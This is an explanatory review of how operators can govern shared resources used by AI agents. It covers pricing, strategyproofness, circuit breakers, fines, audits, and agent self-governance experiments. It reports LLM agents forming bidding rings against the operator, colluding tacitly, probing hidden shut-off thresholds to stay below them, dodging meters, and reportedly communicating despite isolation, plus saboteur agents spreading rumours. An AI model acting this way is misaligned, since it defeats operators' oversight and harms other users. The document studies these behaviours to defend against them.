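Separate agents can have the same effect as one large agent if they coordinate. Suppose C and D agree to buy 70 units between them instead of the 77 they would buy as price-takers. A and B need only 30 units in total, so the market clears at a price of zero. By giving up 7 units, C and D save 178 credits. All 100 units remain in use and the total value from them falls by less than 2 per cent, but the operator earns nothing and the price no longer reflects the resource's scarcity.

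A group that agrees to buy less reduces demand, but demand could exceed the limit if the agreement collapses. At a price of zero, all four agents would request all they need, so demand would jump from 100 units to 130 before the operator could raise the price.

Strategyproof rules don't prevent cooperation either, if agents can pass units to each other. Under the uniform rule, agent A could request 30 units instead of 10 and give D the 16.7 that A can't use. D would then have 43.3 units instead of 35, and C would bear the whole loss. A would lose nothing by doing this, and would profit if D paid it.

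Yao and colleagues also tested whether language-model agents would agree on low bids in the Kelly game. In a prompt, they told the agents that if they all cut their bids by the same factor, they would keep the same shares and pay less. They also suggested bidding low to signal cooperation, matching low bids and punishing high ones. In one game, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2 credits and began at the equilibrium bid of 0.5. One soon cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The first agent decided to stay at 0.1 and wait for the other to match it, so that each would gain 0.90 credits instead of 0.50.

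The paper describes the agents' cooperation on low bids as approaching the social optimum, but it counts only the agents' gains after payment and leaves out the operator's revenue. If two agents value the resource equally, they get the same total value from it at any equal bids, so low bids only keep money from the operator, who would call this a bidding ring. The agents' prompt also recommended the strategy and explained how to enforce it, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would do with an ordinary task.

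The conditions under which cooperation broke down may be more informative. When agents could see only the total of all bids, and not who had bid what, they behaved erratically and didn't reach the cooperative outcome, although the total was all they needed to calculate their own gains. When their valuations differed widely, they abruptly reverted to selfish play. In a related game, where the price rose with the total quantity two agents chose, the agents gradually cut their use from 5 units each to 3.75 but became selfish again as the last round approached. An operator could make bidding rings harder to sustain by publishing only totals, though Yao and colleagues tested mainly one model and report few repetitions.

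Agents may also coordinate even when no one suggests it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that language-model agents collude tacitly when they meet repeatedly in an auction. Tacit collusion needs no agreement or messages, because agents learn from the results that aggressive bids make everyone worse off. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes simulations in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence of the same effect at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms explore too little. After aggressive moves go badly a few times, an algorithm stops trying them and never learns that they would be profitable.

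Not all agents collude in this way. In a second market in *Agent Bazaar*, five sellers competed for a year of simulated trading. On average, 87 per cent of the sellers running on Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those on GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, largely because they undercut one another until they were selling at a loss. No sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt, and they kept prices at nearly twice the cost of their goods. The market was the same for all three models, so an operator can't tell from a market's rules alone whether agents will compete or cooperate.

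Operators also can't assume that agents are unable to make explicit agreements. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another.

### Does a large market make honesty safe?

A common reply to these worries is that they disappear when there are enough agents. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2016) makes this idea precise. A rule is strategyproof in the large if an agent that treats the price as fixed does best by reporting truthfully. The "price" can also be a similar statistic that the rule calculates from everyone's reports, such as a common ceiling.

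The criterion relaxes ordinary strategyproofness in two ways. Honesty needs to be only approximately the best strategy, as long as any gain from lying becomes negligible as the market grows. Azevedo and Budish also judge honesty by its average payoff, given what the others are likely to report, rather than by its payoff in every possible case.

The market-clearing price meets this criterion. The table shows what agent D could gain by holding back if there were more copies of all four agents and capacity grew in proportion. Only one copy of agent D is strategic, and it would use 46.2 units as a price-taker.

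| Number of agents | Most profitable use for one agent D | D's gain from holding back, in credits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6 | 48 |
| 40 | 44.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 46.1 | 0.0006 |

A larger market removes an agent's influence on the price, but a badly chosen rule can still give it a reason to exaggerate. Under proportional sharing, for example, if every agent receives 77 per cent of its request, an agent can get all it needs by inflating its request by 30 per cent, whether there are four agents or a million.

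An operator of a medium-sized market can try to reduce each agent's influence in other ways. In *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) designed an auction in which airlines trade landing slots for artificial credits when an airport loses capacity. The auction splits the airlines into subgroups, finds a price in each, and charges everyone the lowest of these prices. Kim and colleagues prove that an airline's expected gain from misreporting is at most M · q, where M is an upper limit on what an airline could gain from any outcome and q is the greatest probability that a single airline's false report changes the common price.

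More subgroups can make q smaller, because most airlines then have no influence over the subgroup that sets the price. But each subgroup is also smaller and more sensitive to any one member, so the researchers don't claim that splitting always helps. The bound also applies only when one airline lies and the rest are honest. Colluding airlines that controlled one subgroup could lower the price for the whole market, since the lowest price applies to everyone.

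### A thousand copies of one model

The argument from large numbers depends on agents deciding separately. Suppose a market of a thousand agents contains 250 copies of agent D, all running on the same model with the same instructions. If every copy limits itself to 31.6 units, the price falls to 0.23, as it did with four agents, and each copy gains 48 credits. The copies act like one agent with 46 per cent of the need, although each has less than half a per cent.

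Independent agents would probably not keep up this restraint. At a price of 0.23, a copy that stopped holding back would buy 58.6 units and gain another 61 credits. But copies may reason in the same way from the same information, so that either all hold back or none do. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents might also be able to read each other's source code. They cite Tennenholtz, who showed in 2004 that programs with this ability can sustain cooperation even in a game they play only once. A copy of D could follow the rule "hold back if the others run this same program, and otherwise buy as usual". If one copy's program then changed, all the copies would lose the low price, including the one that changed.

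Copies of the same model can move the market together even if none of them acts strategically. Hadfield and Koh consider AI agents that shop on people's behalf and sometimes misjudge what those people want. They say such mistakes don't distort prices if the market is large enough that each buyer has little effect on the price, and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. A thousand copies of one model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. If the model tends to overestimate how long programming tasks take, all its copies will request too many resources, and adding more copies won't correct the error. A misleading web page or a faulty update can also push them all in the same direction.

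Even a weak correlation between agents can make their total use exceed capacity much more often. Suppose each of a thousand agents uses 20 units a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The operator has a capacity of 21,000 units a day, sets no limit on total use, and relies on high and low demands cancelling out. The table shows how often use exceeds capacity at different correlations between agents, if total use is roughly normally distributed. A correlation of 0 means that the agents' use varies independently, and 1 means that it all rises and falls together.

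| Correlation between agents | Standard deviation of total use | Number of independent agents that would average out equally well | Days above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 316 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 1,048 | 91 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 3,176 | 10 | 38% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 46% |

If agents are independent, a margin of 5 per cent prevents almost all breaches, but with a correlation of only 0.01 between them, breaches happen about one day in six. In practice the correlation between copies could be much higher, as it was among the Claude Haiku agents that all crowded onto the same server.

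Correlation undermines any safeguard that relies on averages, such as a fixed price, random admission, or individual limits that add up to more than capacity. A strict limit on total use still holds, but on days of high demand it has to refuse far more work, and all the copies run short at once. Using different models helps less than expected. If the thousand agents were spread evenly over ten unrelated models, and use by copies of the same model always rose and fell together, total use would still exceed capacity on about 38 per cent of days.

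## Penalties, automatic shut-offs and outside checks

When a thousand copies of one model all request more resources at once, total use can pass a safe level before a person notices. An automatic shut-off can respond in time, and because it needs only a reading of total use, it works even if agents misreport their needs or act together. But it doesn't identify an agent that evades its own meter, and it stops useful work along with waste. Operators may therefore also want penalties, audits and charges, though each relies on its own assumptions.

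### Slowing, throttling and stopping

For resources that several organisations share, Reid and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers" like those that halt trading on stock markets. As total use crosses each threshold, the system limits how often agents may make requests, then slows them further, and finally pauses everything. The organisations would also agree to build usage limits into their agents' permissions or a sustainability goal into the agents' instructions, and to test their agents together in a simulation. Reid and colleagues don't expect voluntary restraint to last, because an organisation that holds its agents back loses out to those that don't.

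*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar tiers for markets in which AI agents trade. The triggers include a sudden rise in transactions and one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources. The mildest response raises costs or limits requests for only the fastest agents. The strongest pauses all non-essential activity until overseers have worked out what happened and, if necessary, contained it.

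For the four agents with 100 units of capacity, the tiers might look like this:

| Total use | Response |
|---|---|
| 80 | No agent may start new sub-agents |
| 90 | Agents using more than 25 units may not increase their use |
| 95 | Everything except alarms pauses |

The highest safe threshold depends on how fast use can grow. If use rises by g units a second and the shut-off takes t seconds to measure it and act, the last threshold can be no higher than C − gt, where C is the limit on total use. With a limit of 100, a rise of 2 units a second and a delay of 2 seconds, the threshold can be at most 96, so a pause at 95 works. If many copies start together and use rises by 20 units a second, it reaches 135 before a pause triggered at 95 takes effect. The threshold would then have to be 60 or lower, and the operator would have to keep normal use below it.

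Stopping an agent also has to stop the work it has handed to other agents, so Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track every delegated task. They also ask for a safe way to resume, which could mean letting agents back in groups so they don't all restart at once.

On the open internet, a failure can spread across services that no single operator controls. Reid and colleagues note that financial markets and computer emergency teams offer models for a joint response. But nobody has brought agent service operators together to build one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other people's work. Neither group of researchers reports testing its tiers with AI agents.

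### Should agents know what trips the shut-off?

Both groups advise operators to hide the triggers. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to stay just below any fixed threshold they know about, for example by spacing out bursts of activity. The researchers compare hidden triggers to financial audits, in which a company doesn't know exactly what the auditor will check.

This argument is weaker for a limit on total use than for other kinds of trigger. If the shut-off trips at 95 units and agents keep the total at 94, the limit has worked. Secrecy matters more when the trigger is only an indirect sign of trouble, such as a burst of requests that might be an attack. A published threshold can also cause a rush, because agents that know slowing begins at 80 units have a reason to take what they need before then. However, only a few agents in the Resource Commons experiment treated a visible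 cap as a target.

Hidden triggers make it hard to plan. Suppose agents A and B are together using 30 units, and agent D is about to start a job that needs 60 and is worthless unless it finishes. If D knows that the system pauses above 95, it can safely start. If it knows only that the pause comes between 80 and 100, with every level equally likely, the job has an even chance of being stopped after using at least 50 units. Honest agents would either waste a lot of work or leave capacity idle to be safe.

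A fixed trigger may not stay secret either. An agent that notices when the system slows it down can find a personal threshold between 80 and 100 to the nearest unit in five tries, by halving the range each time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want triggers that change over time, which makes planning even harder. A reasonable compromise is to publish the limits and the consequences of reaching them, and to hide only the timing of audits and the signs the operator uses to detect evasion.

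A shut-off also gives a hostile agent a way to harm the others. If agents A, B and C are using 70 units and D has no work of its own, D can pause them all by wasting 25 units. Hiding the trigger doesn't prevent this, since D can waste 60 units instead.

The operator can limit the damage by cutting only what each agent uses above an equal share of 25 units. A and B then lose nothing, C loses 15, and total use falls to 80. The operator could also stop whichever agent's use has just jumped, but a real emergency can cause the same jump, and a saboteur can spread the increase over several accounts.

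### When a penalty outweighs the gain

A penalty can discourage overuse that the operator can't block, as long as somebody sometimes discovers it. If an agent gains g credits from overuse, an audit detects it with probability q, and the penalty is F credits, overuse doesn't pay when

qF > g

Suppose agent D has a limit of 35 units a day but can get another 20 that its meter doesn't record. On the value curves used for pricing, the extra 20 units are worth 50 credits to D, and the permitted 35 are worth 248. The operator can fine D or suspend it. In the table, D pays nothing for its permitted units, so it loses 248 credits for each day of suspension.

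| Chance of detection | The fine must exceed | Shortest suspension that outweighs the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 credits | 1 day |
| 20% | 250 credits | 2 days |
| 5% | 1,000 credits | 5 days |

The chance of detecting overuse depends on how often the operator audits and how much overuse each audit finds. An operator that audits one day in four and finds 80 per cent of the overuse on those days detects 20 per cent of overuse overall.

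Under the simpler condition in *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), the sanction must exceed the largest gain any agent could make by breaking the rules. This is enough to deter rule-breaking only if detection is certain. In this example, a fine of 51 credits meets the condition, but with a 20 per cent chance of detection D loses only about 10 credits on average and still comes out about 40 ahead.

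Wrongful penalties raise the fine needed to deter cheating. If audits also accuse an honest agent on 2 per cent of days, a fine of 250 means that agent loses an average of 5 credits a day. False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because D risks a fine whether or not it cheats. Cheating adds only 18 percentage points to that risk, so the fine has to exceed 278 credits.

### Penalties for agents that own nothing

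An AI agent has no money unless someone gives it an account, and it has no career or freedom to lose. Reid and colleagues write that an agent "faces no real consequences" for breaking standards of conduct. If D has only 60 credits and nobody else is liable, a fine of 250 can collect only 60. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, D loses 12 credits on average, far less than the 50 it gains.

The operator can fine the principal instead, if it knows who that is. Tomašev and colleagues propose registering every agent, including those created by other agents, under an identifier tied to a verified legal owner. They also suggest that agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes tasks and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. But a deposit of 250 credits is five times the value agent A gets from its daily use, so the rule could shut out small users. Insurance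 might help them, and insurers could charge riskier agents more.

A fine works only if the agent, or a principal who can change its instructions, responds to the loss. An agent that ignores its bill can ignore a fine as well, so Pierucci and colleagues go too far when they argue that the right sanctions make compliance an agent's best choice whatever its internal goals. A suspension stops metered use even if neither the agent nor its principal responds, though the principal may be able to start again under another name.

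### Monitoring and graduated sanctions

Ostrom's research on commons supports monitoring and graduated sanctions, which start small. Starting small limits the harm to an honest agent that misjudged a task or that an audit wrongly accused. Pierucci and colleagues build on her work with what they call a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that change its standing. In one version, violations take an agent from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and good conduct can restore its standing. One program compares the agents' recorded actions with the published rules, and another imposes the sanctions. The rules are separate from the agents, so the same rules can apply to agents running on different models.

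The simplest graph has only two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose, but it treats a small error like a serious abuse. The version with four standings distinguishes between them but has at least eighteen settings, which makes it harder to tune and understand. The graph also conflicts with the advice to hide triggers, because it relies on agents being able to foresee the penalty for a violation.

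Light first sanctions let a calculating agent get away with some violations. With a 20 per cent chance of detection each day, D can overuse for five days on average, gaining 250 credits, before it receives a warning, which carries no penalty. If the next detection means a two-day suspension, D does best to stop. But if the warning expires after ten clean days, D can wait and start again. Letting warnings expire helps honest agents recover from mistakes, so the operator might do so but keep a record of how often each agent receives one.

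Results from human commons may not fully apply to AI agents. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people also follow rules out of moral commitment and concern for their reputation, and that AI systems may lack a reliable equivalent. Compliance would then have to depend more on formal sanctions than it does in a fishing village.

Someone also has to check the records. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations sharing a resource keep a common log, in which each one signs the record of its own agents' actions. A signature shows who vouched for an entry but doesn't prove the entry is true, so an auditor still needs an independent reading, such as one from the meter at the point of supply.

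Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene. They also warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the central enforcement mechanisms and use them for their own benefit.

### Charging for harm to others

Unlike a penalty, a charge for harm applies even when an agent has broken no rule. In the four-agent example of the tragedy of the commons, an extra unit is worth 1 to the agent that takes it and does damage worth 3, of which the other three agents bear 2.25. If the operator charges 2.25 for the unit, the taker ends up 2 worse off, which equals the group's net loss. An agent then takes the unit only if it is worth more than 3 to that agent. Economists call this kind of charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou.

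Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills it with repetitive text makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. They propose a fee for each addition that rises with its similarity to the database's existing contents, so adding text that is 95 per cent redundant would be expensive. They concede that repetition is sometimes useful, and that setting the fee would require a good estimate of the value of information for each kind of problem. They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage prolonged haggling and rapid streams of requests.

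Estimating the harm is the main difficulty. Near a hard limit, a charge set in advance also has the same weakness as a fixed price.

These charges, deposits and shut-offs belong to a larger plan that also covers the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and legal liability. Tomašev and colleagues expect the plan's layers to be robust together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Three safeguards that each fail independently on 10 per cent of days all fail together on one day in a thousand. But a shut-off, a fine and a charge may all rely on the same meter. If that meter reads too low on one day in twenty, all three can fail together on those days. The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it describes many of its measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice".

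### Rules that agents write for themselves

Agents could also write the limits and penalties themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested this with GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the GovSim fishery in which five agents make their own laws. After each round of fishing, agents can propose laws as short computer programs. A law can set catch limits, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member. The software tries out each law on a copy of the game and shows voters a summary of the effects. If a majority approves, the law runs in every later round.

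Each agent needs 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for the group, and drops out permanently if its catch and savings can't cover that. The fish left after each round double in number, up to the lake's capacity, so agents can safely catch half of a full lake. Rehm ran eight models five times each in three versions of the lake. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. A group that expelled a member could still count as a success.

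| Sustainable catch by the end | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 32.5 units | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 28 units | 0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seemed to help when there was enough fish for everyone, but the evidence is weak. The improvement was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.211). Lawmaking had no significant benefit in the two versions where fish were scarcer.

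In the scarcest version, where 28 units could feed exactly four agents, agents proposed expelling someone but seldom approved it. Across all three versions, 35.4 per cent of proposed catch limits passed, compared with 1.6 per cent of proposed expulsions whose summary named the agent to be expelled. When Rehm let one agent enact laws without a vote, every expulsion law passed, but only 15 per cent of groups survived without starvation.

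Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised survival in the scarcest version from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Extended reasoning raised survival by the same amount, but all eleven of those groups survived by losing members. The reserve was large enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units in every round, so the lake's capacity alone doesn't explain why 29 groups failed with it. To survive, groups also had to limit their fishing and pass laws to share out the reserve.

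The way Rehm presented a law strongly affected the vote. In a separate test, agents voted on versions of one law that included an expulsion. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the summary named an agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. A difference remained even when voters were shown the full program. A majority vote among agents is therefore weak evidence that a rule is wise, or even that the voters gave much weight to its consequences. The operator still has to decide what the laws may change, as Rehm did, because a majority might vote to raise its own total limit if it could.

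### A market in which mediation did best

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared fines and other sanctions with a way of preventing cheating in advance. Their 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without handing over its own. After 50 rounds, the researchers added 4 agents that always cheated. They added 4 more after 100 rounds and another 8 after 150.

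With mediation, agents started by proposing and voting on rules for a neutral program, the mediator. If both sides of a trade then handed the trade to the mediator, neither could cheat. Under the escalating fines, adapted from a companion paper to *Institutional AI*, a monitor first warned offenders, then fined them 2, 4 and 6 points, and finally suspended them for three rounds. The table shows the honest agents' average total gains over the rounds.

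| | First 50 rounds, no disruptive agents | Last 50 rounds, 16 disruptive agents | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing new trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Escalating fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 206 | 189 | 852 |
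| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Agents used the mediator for 57.8 per cent of trades. Escalating fines made no difference before the disruption but helped afterwards, and they produced the most equal gains. The market where agents could pay to punish others did worst. Ng and Shen attribute this to each agent leaving the rest to pay for punishment, but that can't explain the whole result. If nobody had punished anyone, this market should have done about as well as the one with communication only, but it earned 43 per cent less.

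The researchers then replaced the simple cheats with disruptive agents running on a language model, and improved the agents' instructions over six versions. The most harmful version spread rumours that couldn't be checked by honest agents and flooded those agents with tempting offers. It cut the total under mediation by 13.3 per cent, to 1,350, but the market kept working.

Each of these figures comes from a single run. The first version of the sabotage instructions raised honest agents' gains by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen attribute this to the extra trade the saboteurs brought, but chance could also produce a difference of that size. Mediation beat the second-best method by a similar margin, 15 per cent, so the exact ranking could easily change in a repeat.

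Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. For a shared resource, the nearest equivalent is to cut agents off at their limits and keep penalties for whatever the cut-off can't prevent. Mediation is harder to apply here because it protects the two sides of a trade from each other, whereas an agent that overuses a shared resource harms others who never agreed to any exchange with it.
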